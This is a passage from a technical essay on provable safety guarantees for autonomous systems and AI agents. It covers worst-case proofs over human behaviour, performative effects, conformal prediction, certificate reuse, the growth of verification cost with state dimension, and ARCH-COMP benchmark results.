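A proof avoids this problem only within its model. The pendulum's certificate covers the worst state and every disturbance the model allows, so no search among them can invalidate it. Likewise, if the true process belongs to an ambiguity set, a worst-case bound over the set holds however the agent chooses its actions. If a model is accurate only on average, checking the chosen action with a second model is a partial remedy. The second model's estimate has no such bias if its errors are independent of the first's, but this works only while the agent can't retry until an action passes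 both checks.

Attackers can also cause errors. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could induce mispredictions in world models for AI agents with a success rate of up to 95%.

### Proving the worst case over human behaviour

Dalrymple and colleagues treat human behaviour as nondeterministic, which in computer science means that no probabilities are assigned to the possible choices. They require the proof to hold for everything on a list of what people might do, partly because an accurate model of people would itself amount to a general AI.

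This deals well with performativity. If the list contains everything people might do after deployment, the proof doesn't depend on how or why they change. The agent also can't benefit from misjudging people, because the proof already assumes that they do the worst thing on the list.

The drawback of worst-case control is that the agent has to prepare for behaviour that almost never happens. Suppose a pedestrian standing one metre from a car's path could step out at any moment at two metres per second. She could be in the way within half a second. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared as soon as she moves can stop by then only if it was travelling below about 13 km/h. A car guaranteed to stop in time would therefore have to crawl past everyone standing near the kerb. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025)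 calls such control overly conservative.

The engineer can shorten the list by ruling out sudden steps into the road, but the evidence for doing so would come from streets without autonomous cars. Pedestrians who learn that these cars always brake might step out more often, and the shorter list would then be wrong because of the car's caution. The method handles performativity only if the list describes how pedestrians will behave after deployment.

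The full list gives no useful bound for a chatbot, because its readers might do anything with an answer. It works best where people can act only through a narrow interface, such as a machine with three buttons.

### Predicting the response with a game

A game model replaces the list with a prediction. The developer moves first by deploying a policy, and people then respond in whatever way serves them best. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Perdomo and colleagues apply it to a bank that announces a rule for granting loans. Each applicant can change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, and chooses the change that gives the largest benefit after subtracting its cost:

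$$x' = \arg\max_{x'}\ \big[\,u(x', \theta) - c(x', x)\,\big]$$

The simulation starts from real credit data. An applicant's benefit is a lower predicted chance of default, and the cost grows with the square of the change. Applicants therefore shift each changeable feature in proportion to the weight the bank gives it, and doubling the cost halves the shift. The bank can therefore calculate the distribution map in advance, and its best strategy in the game is the model that predicts best after everyone has responded.

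This keeps the agent more useful than the worst-case approach does, because the agent doesn't have to guard against things nobody would want to do. For example, a car could assume that pedestrians don't want to be hit. However, the guarantee now depends on knowing what people want and how well they pursue it. A rule that is safe for sensible pedestrians may endanger a child who chases a ball without weighing the risks.

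Computation is a further obstacle. Mandal and colleagues note that finding the best policy to commit to is NP-hard in games with many steps, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. For a safety claim, the developer needs only a bound for one given policy, which may be easier to compute. A game model is most convincing where people's aims are simple and stable, as with loan applicants who want the loan. It is less convincing for a general assistant, whose users have many different aims that may change after they talk to it.

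### Limiting the agent's influence

Another way to keep a bound valid is to limit how much the agent can change the world. In the announced-risk example, suppose the slope is 1.5 when every car on the road is autonomous and rises in proportion to their share. At a share of 20%, the slope is 0.3 and a bound of about 1.4% stays true, but most people have to do without the cars. At a share of two thirds or more, no useful bound exists.

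Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit each change of policy instead. Their planner steers a vehicle near pedestrians whose behaviour it doesn't know. It runs the current policy many times and calculates the radius $q$ around the pedestrian's predicted path that contains the real path in at least 90% of runs, with some allowance for sampling error. This technique is called conformal prediction, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, only that new runs resemble the recorded ones. A new policy breaks that assumption, because the pedestrian reacts to it. So before switching from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$, the planner widens the radius to

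$$r = q + \beta\,\lVert \pi' - \pi \rVert,$$

where $\beta$ limits how far a change in the vehicle's actions can move the pedestrian. A small change of policy needs only a small margin.

The planner has to avoid a loop in which a wider radius changes the policy, the new policy changes how the pedestrian moves, and that movement requires a still wider radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues measure this loop's strength with a gain, much like the slope in the announced-risk example. Their simple update rule requires a gain below 1, and their proof of convergence requires a gain below 1/3.

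In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the method kept its 90% target while the radius shrank, so the car could take more direct routes. When the planner recalibrated after each round but left out the extra margin, the pedestrian almost never stayed within the predicted region in the early rounds. In a simulation with six quadcopters, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, even though the gain of 0.6 was too high for the convergence theorem to apply. No version of the planner caused a collision there, probably because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

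Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply the theory of Perdomo and colleagues to the same problem. They recalibrate repeatedly without the extra margin and prove convergence if the loop is weak enough. In simulations with two or three vehicles, the success rate improved by up to 9.6% over other methods based on conformal prediction. But they aim for safety under the final, stable policy, so the rounds before it are less protected. One method reviewed in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides a guarantee about the long-run average, which would also permit a cluster of failures just after an update.

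The guarantee with the extra margin comes closest here to a certificate that still holds after people react, but it is far from certifying a failure probability of one in a million. Supporting that figure would take about 1.5 trillion runs after every update under the formula for the sampling allowance, and three million under the simple testing rule of $3/p$. The margin also depends on $\beta$, which someone has to know or estimate, and there may be no usable $\beta$ for a pedestrian who panics when a car comes slightly too close. The planner must also start from an already safe policy and can improve it only in small steps.

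For general AI, the consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose should keep a system from learning to steer people, but its answers would still affect them. A limit on influence also conflicts with the purpose of systems such as a tutor or a doctor's assistant, which are useful because they change what people do.

### Reusing a certificate after a local change

When a change has already happened, engineers may be able to save part of the old proof. Lutz and colleagues do this with VeRecycle, the method that reduced the warehouse robot's guarantee from 0.88 to 0.70 after an obstacle appeared in a neighbouring room. The engineer specifies the region where the dynamics may have changed, but not how they changed. The software finds the lowest value that the certificate $V$ takes in that region, and the new guarantee is

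$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\!\left(p,\ 1 - \frac{1}{\min V}\right).$$

This follows from the casino argument. $V$ starts at no more than 1 and doesn't rise on average outside the changed region, so the robot has at most a $1/\min V$ chance of reaching that region, where $\min V$ is the lowest value of $V$ inside it. The proof then treats every visit as a failure. For the warehouse robot, the lowest value in the room was about 3.3, so the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure is $1 - 1/3.3$, or about 0.70. If the lowest value is below 1, no guarantee remains. Lutz and colleagues prove that this formula gives the best guarantee the old certificate can support without further knowledge of the change, because the robot might get stuck in the region.

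Tests of VeRecycle covered 63 combinations of a task and a changed room. It needed roughly a thousandth of the computing time of certifying again from scratch, which took about 15 minutes on average. For longer routes that combine several controllers, VeRecycle guaranteed an average success probability of 0.38, compared with 0.20 for certification from scratch and 0.42 for a slower method that refined the old certificates. VeRecycle can also choose a new route. In one example, a spill in one room reduced the guarantee for the robot's usual route to zero, and VeRecycle found a detour with a guarantee of at least 0.33.

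The resulting guarantee is weaker, and the robot often has to avoid part of the building. The method also requires knowing where the change happened. It works for a spill, and it might work for drivers who behave differently only at one junction. But if drivers become more aggressive everywhere, the changed region includes the places where the car starts, where $V$ is at most 1, so the old certificate supports no useful guarantee.

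### Measuring the response

Staged deployment could settle much of the dispute about performativity. A company could introduce certified cars in ten cities but not in ten similar ones, and record near misses in both groups for several years while the share of autonomous cars in the first group rises from 1% to 5% to 20%. If near misses per kilometre levelled off at each stage, and each stage added less than the one before, engineers could estimate people's response to the cars and widen their bounds to match. If the rate kept climbing, a bound certified at the start would be useless, however careful its proof. The trial has to be long because people adapt slowly, and the company would have to freeze the cars' driving policy during each stage to separate the effects of people's adaptation from those of its own updates.

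Such a trial is harder when a developer releases a general agent worldwide on a single day, because no comparison group remains. A gradual release by country or profession would provide some evidence, though people in different countries influence one another.

Selection is easier to test. Developers could let an agent choose actions in a sandbox, count harmless failures, and compare the observed failure rate with the predicted one. If the predicted rate is one in 1,000 but the true rate for the chosen actions is one in 100, then 1,000 trials will produce about ten failures instead of one. Developers should repeat the test with the agent choosing among 10, 1,000 and 100,000 candidates. If the gap widens with the number of candidates, a risk estimate measured with today's agent will be too low for a successor that searches more of them.

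## How the cost of a bound grows with the size of the model

Adding variables to the model can close several of the gaps in certified bounds. If the state includes the motor's temperature or the aggressiveness of nearby drivers, a proof can also cover fires and annoyed drivers. But with the standard methods, each new variable multiplies the work of proving a bound, often by a factor of around 100.

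### Replacing a continuous system with cells

The growth is easiest to see in finite abstraction, which replaces the continuous system with a Markov model that has a limited number of states. The chance of each move depends only on the current state. Laurenti and Lahijanian apply it to the same random walk as before, which moves with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step and has to stay within 1 of the centre for ten steps. The method has three stages:

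1. The software divides the safe range, from −1 to 1, into cells. With a width of 0.1 there are 20 of them, and everything outside the range forms one more cell, the unsafe one.
2. For each pair of cells, the software bounds the probability of moving from one to the other in a single step. This probability depends on where in its cell the walk is. From the cell between 0 and 0.1, the chance of landing in the next cell up is 13.6% if the walk is at 0 and 34.1% if it is at 0.1, so the software records the interval from 13.6% to 34.1%.
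3. Starting from the last step and working backwards, the software computes the highest risk of failure that the intervals allow from each cell.

If $r_k(i)$ is the bound on the risk from cell $i$ at step $k$, the third stage computes

$$r_k(i) = \max_{t}\ \sum_j t_j\, r_{k+1}(j),$$

where the probabilities $t_j$ have to lie in their intervals and add up to 1. Suppose that from some cell the system moves to cell A with a probability of 60–80%, to cell B with 10–30%, and to the unsafe cell with 1–5%. The risk of a later failure is 1% from A and 10% from B. The worst combination is 65% for A, 30% for B and 5% for the unsafe cell, which gives a risk of about 8.7%. The best combination gives 3.7%. The true risk lies somewhere between the two.

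If the controller can choose among several actions, the finite model is an interval Markov decision process, and the software picks the action with the lowest worst-case risk in each cell. If the controller is a given neural network, the software has to bound the network's outputs over each cell. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) computes upper bounds on the transition probabilities for such systems. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2022) builds the finite model for a system whose dynamics are given by a neural network, as in a learned world model.

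### Why smaller cells give better bounds

Part of the error comes from using one interval for a whole cell. If the cells are 0.02 wide instead of 0.1, the chance of moving from the cell just above 0 to the next one up lies between 7.6% and 7.9%, so the worst case can be off by much less.

The rest comes from combinations of probabilities that no real state could produce. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which 20% of disturbances always carry the system into one of two cells. Either cell might be the one reached, so the lower bound for each is zero, and the worst-case calculation can set both probabilities to zero at once. The paper's alternative keeps the 20% as a fixed probability and takes the worst case only over which of the two cells the system lands in. The paper proves that this never gives a looser bound on the same grid.

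For the random walk, ordinary intervals give a lower bound on the safety probability of 75.1% with cells of width 0.1 and 97.5% with cells of width 0.02. The true probability is 98.84%, so making the cells five times narrower reduces the error from about 24 percentage points to just over one. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that this bound converges to the true value as the cells shrink, and show that the certificates' bounds do not always do so.

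### A hundred cells per axis

A width of 0.02 means 100 cells for one variable. With two variables, each of those cells splits into another 100, and so on:

| State variables | Cells | Time to visit each cell once, at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10^6$ | 0.001 seconds |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 17 minutes |
| 12 | $10^{24}$ | 32 million years |

Twelve variables are enough for the position, velocity, orientation and rotation of one drone, with nothing about the wind or the people below.

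The software also needs an interval for every move between cells, which adds to the computation. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 acts on each variable, three standard deviations either way span 30 cells along one axis and 27,000 cells in three dimensions. The million cells in the first row would therefore need about 27 billion intervals. Making the cells five times narrower multiplies their number by 5 for one variable and by 244 million for twelve.

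Gracia and Lahijanian tested their methods on systems with two to four variables. Their tighter method can be up to ten times faster than ordinary intervals in favourable cases, but they expect it to need relatively more computation as the number of variables increases.

### A compact certificate still needs a large grid

A neural certificate seems to avoid this problem because it is so small. A certificate network of the size that Žikelić and colleagues used in 2022 has 17,025 parameters with two inputs and would have only 18,305 with twelve.

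The hard part is checking a bound, because the verifier works through a grid of states and needs a safety margin to cover the states between grid points. At 100 points per axis, the grid grows from 10,000 points for two variables to $10^{24}$ for twelve.

The cells also have to get narrower as the number of variables grows. Žikelić and colleagues measure the distance between two states by adding up the differences in all the variables, so each extra variable puts the corners of a cell further from its middle. To keep the same safety margin in twelve dimensions as in two, the cells have to be a sixth as wide, which multiplies their number by another two billion.

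*Training with Hard Constraints* uses small cells only where the conditions nearly fail, which delays the growth but doesn't remove it. Polynomial certificates can sometimes avoid a grid, but they also grow with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree four has up to 15 terms in two variables, 1,820 in twelve and about 42 billion in a thousand.

### The size of an AI world model

AI world models are far larger than the systems in these experiments. DreamerV2, from 2020, learned to play Atari games by practising inside its own world model. The random part of that model's state has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which gives $32^{32} = 2^{160}$ combinations, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$. A grid over 24 variables with 100 cells per axis has about as many cells. The DreamerV2 count excludes the continuous part of the state, which serves as the model's memory. World models that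 generate detailed video probably need much larger states.

Almost none of these combinations would occur in a game. An agent that visited a billion of them would have seen fewer than one in $10^{39}$. But a verifier can skip a combination only if it can prove that the system never reaches it.

A huge number of states doesn't rule out a proof. A program that sorts three 64-bit numbers has $2^{192}$ states, but engineers can still prove it correct because one argument about the code covers every case. A trained network has much less structure that such an argument could use, so verifiers usually divide its inputs into pieces and check each one. For large world models, the numbers above are a strong argument only against this piece-by-piece approach.

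### Splitting the task into stages

One way to reduce the work is composition, which means proving things about small parts and combining the results. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) tests this on a robot that has to cross a building of nine rooms without touching a wall. The 2022 method couldn't certify any probability of success for the whole trip. The new method gives each move between rooms its own neural controller and certificate, then searches for a chain of certified moves that leads to the goal.

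It found a route with three stages, certified at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these gives a guarantee of about 33% for the whole trip, which is far too low for a real robot.

The paper also proves a tighter bound from the same certificate, which helps reduce the computation needed. A robot that moves only a short distance per step can't jump from a safe state to a wall. In one illustration, the certificate falls by 1% per step on average, and would take about 200 steps to climb from 1 to a danger level of 100 even if every disturbance pushed it upwards. The old bound on the probability of failure was 1 in 100, and the new one is about 1 in 750. Proving 1 in 750 with the old bound would require a certificate that climbs to about 750, which would be steeper and need a finer grid.

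Splitting a task into stages does not reduce the number of variables, and the robot has only two. Someone also has to define the stages in advance, and each certificate has to hold for every state in which the previous stage might end. This is easy when the stages are rooms in a building, but much harder for an assistant that has to negotiate a contract.

### Splitting the system into parts

*Compositional Design of Safety Controllers for Large-Scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Zaker, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2024) divides the system itself into subsystems. Its largest example has 1,000 subsystems with one variable each, and in one version they form a ring in which each subsystem affects the next. The software finds a certificate for a single subsystem and treats the neighbouring one as a disturbance. The certificate for the whole ring is then the average of the 1,000 separate certificates.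 Because the subsystems are identical, the software has to find only one polynomial with five terms instead of one with 42 billion. The controllers are also polynomials, not neural networks.

This works only if the rooms affect each other weakly. In one version of the example, the certificate for a single room shrinks by about 1% per step, apart from the effect of noise, but the certificate for the ring shrinks by only 0.1%, because the neighbours' influence cancels most of the decrease. A slightly stronger influence would probably make the proof fail.

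The result is also narrow, because in the proof the ring is unsafe only if all 1,000 room variables are in the danger zone, between 9 and 10, at once. A single room's certificate is at least 7.2 in the danger zone and at most about 0.07 at the start. If one room overheats, the average over all rooms rises by only about 0.007. Roughly ten rooms would have to overheat together before the average exceeded the level allowed at the start, so the certificate gives no useful bound on the chance that one particular room fails.

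Later work relies on other kinds of structure. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reuses neural certificates from smaller networks with an equivalent structure, so the software needs to verify only a minimal network. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) adds up separate certificates, but requires subsystems in which starting from a higher state never leads to a lower state later than starting from a lower one would.

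Composition is the most promising way to get proofs for large engineered systems, because engineers often design them as similar parts with limited connections. But those connections can matter most when something goes wrong, as when one overloaded power line shifts its load to the next. A general AI agent would be harder to divide into parts, because one that can send email, write code and make payments connects people and machines that previously had little to do with each other.

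### Sampling

The number of random trials needed for a statistical claim doesn't depend on the number of variables, because each run counts only as a success or a failure. Three million failure-free runs are enough for a claim of one failure in a million, whether the model has two variables or $2^{160}$ states. A larger model only makes each run slower. At one second per run, a thousand computers would finish in 50 minutes. The same reasoning applies to a road test, which samples from real traffic, even though traffic has more variables than anyone could list.

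With sampling, the engineer can make a claim only about the average over the distribution of starting states, not about every one. If one starting state in ten million always leads to failure, three million runs will probably miss it.

Sampling is also difficult to use over unlimited time horizons. Žikelić and colleagues point out that a finite run cannot show that a system will never reach its target, so statistical methods usually assume a time limit. If a method draws new samples before each action, there is also a risk each time that the sample might be misleading, and that risk adds up over the actions.

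Some methods combine samples with cells. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) uses recorded noise to estimate the intervals when the noise distribution is unknown. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers systems whose equations are also unknown, but nonlinear systems need a known Lipschitz constant. The samples replace missing knowledge, but the software still has to divide the state space, so the number of cells grows as before.

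Sampling is the only one of these methods that anyone could apply to a large world model today without first finding some special structure. It would produce a claim about the model with a stated confidence, and that claim would hold only if the sampled situations resembled those in deployment.

### Learning a small model and measuring its error

In the last approach, a neural network compresses the agent's observations into a much smaller state, and the developer verifies a small model that uses only that state. A 14-bit state, for example, has only 16,384 values, which a computer can check one by one. The developer then measures how far the small model's predictions differ from what really happens.

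If the compressed state still shows whether a failure has occurred, the error per step adds up over a deployment, as it does for any other model. But the developer can average the error over the states the agent visits in the real world, so errors in places it never visits don't count. This average is valid only for the policy she measured it with. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the data contain almost nothing about the forklifts that use it. Delgrange writes that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume either fixed data or a fully explored environment. He proposes updating them while the agent runs and treating a route like the shortcut as uncertified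 until there are enough data.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiments. It cites earlier work as evidence that agents can learn world models with a measurable error. It also discusses methods that accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under every world model consistent with the data, but says these methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

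Delgrange also suggests that a language model could write a small world model when the agent meets something new. If a corridor is blocked, the language model would write a short program describing the situation, a probabilistic model checker would test the program against the specification, and the language model would correct any errors the checker found. The agent would then act, collect more data and repeat the process. Checking a program with a few thousand states takes little compute, however many variables the warehouse has, but the language model has to choose which of them to include. If it leaves out the forklifts, a shortcut will pass the check even if the agent is likely to hit a forklift there.

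## What existing verification results say about tractability

Researchers compare verification tools every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with shared benchmarks. In its category for stochastic models, the tools prove or estimate the probability that a system stays safe or reaches a target. The results from this category and the papers on neural certificates show roughly how large a system anyone can certify today.

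### The competition from 2018 to 2026

*ARCH−COMP18 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues) lists five benchmarks and six tools for the category's first edition. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) says that 18 tools had together covered 12 established benchmarks by 2025. Six tools produced results that year, three of them for the first time. In the selection below, IntervalMDP.jl divides the state space into cells, PRoTECT searches for a polynomial certificate, and SySCoRe shrinks the model before dividing it.

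| System | State variables | Horizon | Tool | Certified probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot | 2 | Unlimited | IntervalMDP.jl | 99.98% on average | 20 s |
| Anaesthesia | 3 | 10 steps | IntervalMDP.jl | 99.98% at best, 34% on average | 1 s |
| Integrator chain | 3 | 5 steps | PRoTECT | 75% | 32 s |
| Building temperature | 4 | 6 steps | IntervalMDP.jl | 8% at best | 0.2 s |
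| Building temperature | 4, reduced to 2 | 6 steps | SySCoRe | 97.3% at best | 40 s |
| Building temperature | 7 | 6 steps | IntervalMDP.jl | Below $10^{-10}$ | 2.2 hours |
| Building temperature | 7, reduced to 2 | 6 steps | SySCoRe | 97.3% at best | 71 s |
| Car | 7 | Finite | IntervalMDP.jl | 0 | 31 hours |

"At best" means from the most favourable starting state. This is a much weaker claim than the pendulum's 92.1%, which is a lower bound for the worst permitted starting state. The teams also used different computers, so the times are only roughly comparable.

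None of these systems has a neural controller. The software either computes its own controller, which chooses an action for each cell, or checks a system that has no controller.

The competition has grown more in variety than in dimension. The anaesthesia and building benchmarks both date from 2018, and a new tool still could not solve the building one in 2025. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* describes the tools as at an early stage compared with those for systems without probabilities. In 2025 the organisers added simplified benchmarks, partly because tools that divide the state space struggle with many variables. Newer tools handle more kinds of problem, including those with unlimited time horizons, and some run on graphics processors.

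EasyChair's *ARCH26*, the list of abstracts for the 2026 edition, does not include the stochastic category, although PRoTECT competed in the category for nonlinear systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers four tools and 12 benchmarks in the separate category for neural controllers. Such tools usually compute the set of states a system can reach, without calculating probabilities.

### Neural certificates from 2022 to 2026

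Most results that combine a neural network with a certified probability come from separate papers, and the systems are even smaller. The table lists the largest systems and the highest probabilities, with a dash where a figure is missing.

| Work | Controller | State variables | Noise | Certified probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues, 2022 | Neural | 2 | Bounded | 90–93% | Up to 3 hours |
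| Badings and colleagues, 2024 | Neural | 2 | Bounded | 99.9999% | 1–3 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues, 2024 | Neural | 3 | Bounded | 99.99–99.9999% | 7–8 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues, 2024 | Neural | 4 | Bounded | 99.99%, in half the runs | Under 90 minutes |
| Neustroev and colleagues, 2025 | Neural, trained beforehand | 2 | Brownian | – | About 2 minutes |
| *Training with Hard Constraints*, 2026 | Neural | 3 | Brownian | 95% | 23 hours |
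| *Training with Hard Constraints*, 2026 | None trained | 5 | Brownian | 95% | 32 hours |

The networks are also small. For a two-variable system, the 2022 certificate has about 17,000 parameters, and the one from Badings and colleagues, which has one more hidden layer, has about 34,000. A small language model has around 100,000 times as many.

These methods also need some tuning by hand. Badings and colleagues took controllers from four other reinforcement learning algorithms and tried to certify 99.9999% for each. Most attempts succeeded, but a setting that worked well on one task could fail on another, and they found it hard to choose one for every task. On the collision-avoidance task, under one setting, controllers from two of the algorithms passed after 100,000 training steps but could not be certified reliably after a million.

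Certified probabilities have improved much faster than the number of variables handled, mainly through the use of logarithms. Over four years, that number rose from two to five, and the five-variable result did not involve training a controller.

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, the time rose from 14 seconds with two variables to almost 32 hours with five, which is a factor of about 20 for each extra variable. At that rate, a single drone, which has 12 variables, would take nearly five million years on the same computer. This is a crude extrapolation from one method and one family of systems, but it suggests that faster computers alone won't be enough.

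### The argument from small systems

The pessimistic argument is that if researchers struggle to certify a car described by seven variables, they have little hope of certifying an AI agent that acts in the open world. The benchmarks are also easy because the verification software receives the equations of motion and the noise distribution, which nobody could supply for an open-ended agent. At the present pace, it would take decades before the methods could handle as many variables as even modest machines require.

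The competition picks benchmarks to compare tools, so they are an imperfect guide to the limit of what is possible. The 12 benchmarks include a sewage facility with 11 continuous variables, for which the tool hpnmg took a tenth of a second to compute an overflow probability of about one in a million. It could do so because the model contains only one random variable, so the number of state variables is a poor measure of difficulty on its own. The full integrator chain has 50 variables, although the new tools attempted versions with two or three.

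Another benchmark models two cars changing lanes at once, with five continuous variables per car and a simple hand-designed steering rule. Ordinary simulation recorded no collisions in some settings. In one of those settings, a more efficient method, which copies the simulated runs that come closest to a crash, estimated the risk at about 5 in 10 million. The result is not a proof, but it shows that very small probabilities can be estimated in a ten-variable model.

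The failures in the first table still count as evidence, because the tools' own developers chose the settings. The car's zero is the less informative of the two, because a better-aligned grid might have given a positive figure. Each cell was 4 units wide in the two position variables, and none fitted entirely inside the target, so the software could never prove that the car had arrived. For the building, IntervalMDP.jl used 4.9 million cells on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, but its lower bound was close to zero and its upper bound close to 100%, which ruled out almost nothing. Using a thousand times as many cells would make each one only 2.7 times narrower along each of the seven axes.

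### Proving things about a smaller model

A guarantee may not need all seven variables. The building specification only requires the temperature in one zone to stay within half a degree of 20 °C for six steps, so SySCoRe replaces the full model with a two-variable model and bounds the difference between them. For the four-variable building, it proves that the temperatures in the two models stay within about 0.12 degrees of each other, except with a probability of about 0.5% per step. The final bound accounts for both the temperature difference and this probability.

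SySCoRe certified a probability of 97.3% for the seven-variable building model in 71 seconds, while IntervalMDP.jl took over two hours to produce an almost uninformative bound. Longer horizons increased the calculation time to as much as 13 minutes, but the best certified probability fell only to 95.4%. These results are the best evidence in the competition against judging tractability by the number of variables.

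The reduction works because SySCoRe has the full model, which is linear, and can prove how closely the reduced model follows it. Nobody has bounded the difference between the competition's seven-variable car model and its simplified three-variable version. The tool AMYTISS found a success probability of about 99% for the simplified version in under six minutes, but that result applies only to the three-variable model.

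Developers of a general AI agent would have no full model to compare a small one with, so they would have to measure the small model's error from data instead of proving a bound on it. Abstraction is therefore a good answer to the objection that proofs take too much computation, but it does little to address the objection that the model may be wrong.

### What AI-written proofs would speed up

Several proposals, including ARIA's, rely on AI to write most of the proofs. In the 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Ordinary software checks whether each program meets its specification, so the check doesn't require trusting the language model. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and the software cannot check whether a specification describes what people want.

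Neural certificate methods use a learner to propose a certificate and a verifier to check it. *Training with Hard Constraints* merges the two steps, so an error in its bounding code could affect both the training and the proof. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues checked their 2026 experiments more independently. They tested the certificate conditions directly, then confirmed the probabilities with PRISM, a separate model checker. This was possible because their grid worlds were finite.

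A better method of finding neural certificates would save only part of the time that certification takes, because the verifier would still have to check the final certificate over the whole state space. In the experiments by Badings and colleagues, a typical benchmark needs 3–10 verifier passes of around 20 seconds each, while pre-training the controller takes less than 30 seconds. A learner that proposed a valid certificate at the first attempt would need only one pass, but the time for that pass grows with the dimension of the state space.

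AI could help much more by finding a different kind of proof. Noticing that only two of a building's seven variables matter saves far more work than fitting a certificate quickly. The logarithm was a similar idea, and AI could in principle find others. The Dafny and Lean results are only indirect evidence that it can, because writing code that meets a specification is a different task from finding hidden structure in a noisy physical system.

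Progress in proof-writing has even less bearing on whether the models are accurate. In the competition, even small systems have been hard to specify correctly. The organisers report confusion between implementations about the correct equations for the seven-variable building, including whether they contain a control input at all. For the four-variable version, PRoTECT certified 99.9% in about two seconds, but the published set of starting states lies outside the published state space. This is presumably a misprint, but it is unclear what the 99.9% covers.

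Two tools also give incompatible results for the sewage facility. In one setting, hpnmg gives an overflow probability of $9.73 \times 10^{-7}$ with an estimated error of about one in a trillion, while ProbReach gives an upper bound of $9.15 \times 10^{-7}$. The results may differ because the teams wrote slightly different models of the facility.

AI would be good at catching mistakes like these, for instance by translating every team's model into one formal language and comparing them. But somebody still has to collect the data. The water distribution benchmark, new in 2025, takes its noise from 88 days of consumption by 3,700 customers of a Danish utility. If a dangerous surge in demand happens about once a year, those 88 days have only about a one in five chance of including one. If they don't, even an AI that reads the data perfectly can't find a surge in it, although it might know from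 other towns' records that surges happen.

The evidence on AI-written proofs gives good reason to expect more proofs, produced with less effort, but very little reason to expect physical models to be accurate about rare events.

### Results that would change the picture

The seven-variable car would be a good test of scale. A strong result would certify a neural controller for it at 99.9% from every start in a stated set, within a day, without a researcher choosing which variables to drop. An outside team should then check the proof with its own software. The growth in computing time with each extra variable would matter more than the single result. If each one doubled the time instead of multiplying it by 20, the calculation that takes 32 hours for five variables would take less than six months for 12, and engineers could start certifying whole drones.

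Such a result should persuade a sceptic that proofs can cover useful machines, but it would not address doubts about the models. To test those, an AI could write models of 50 different machines from their manuals and operating records, with a certified bound of one in 1,000 on each machine's failure probability. A team not involved in the modelling would then run each machine 3,000 times in ordinary use. If nearly all the machines stayed within their bounds, including those moved to new surroundings, it would be reasonable to trust AI-written models of machines much more than it is now.

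If AI becomes far better at finding proofs over the next few years but neural certificates still cannot handle more than five or six variables, then a shortage of skilled proof-writers was never the main obstacle.
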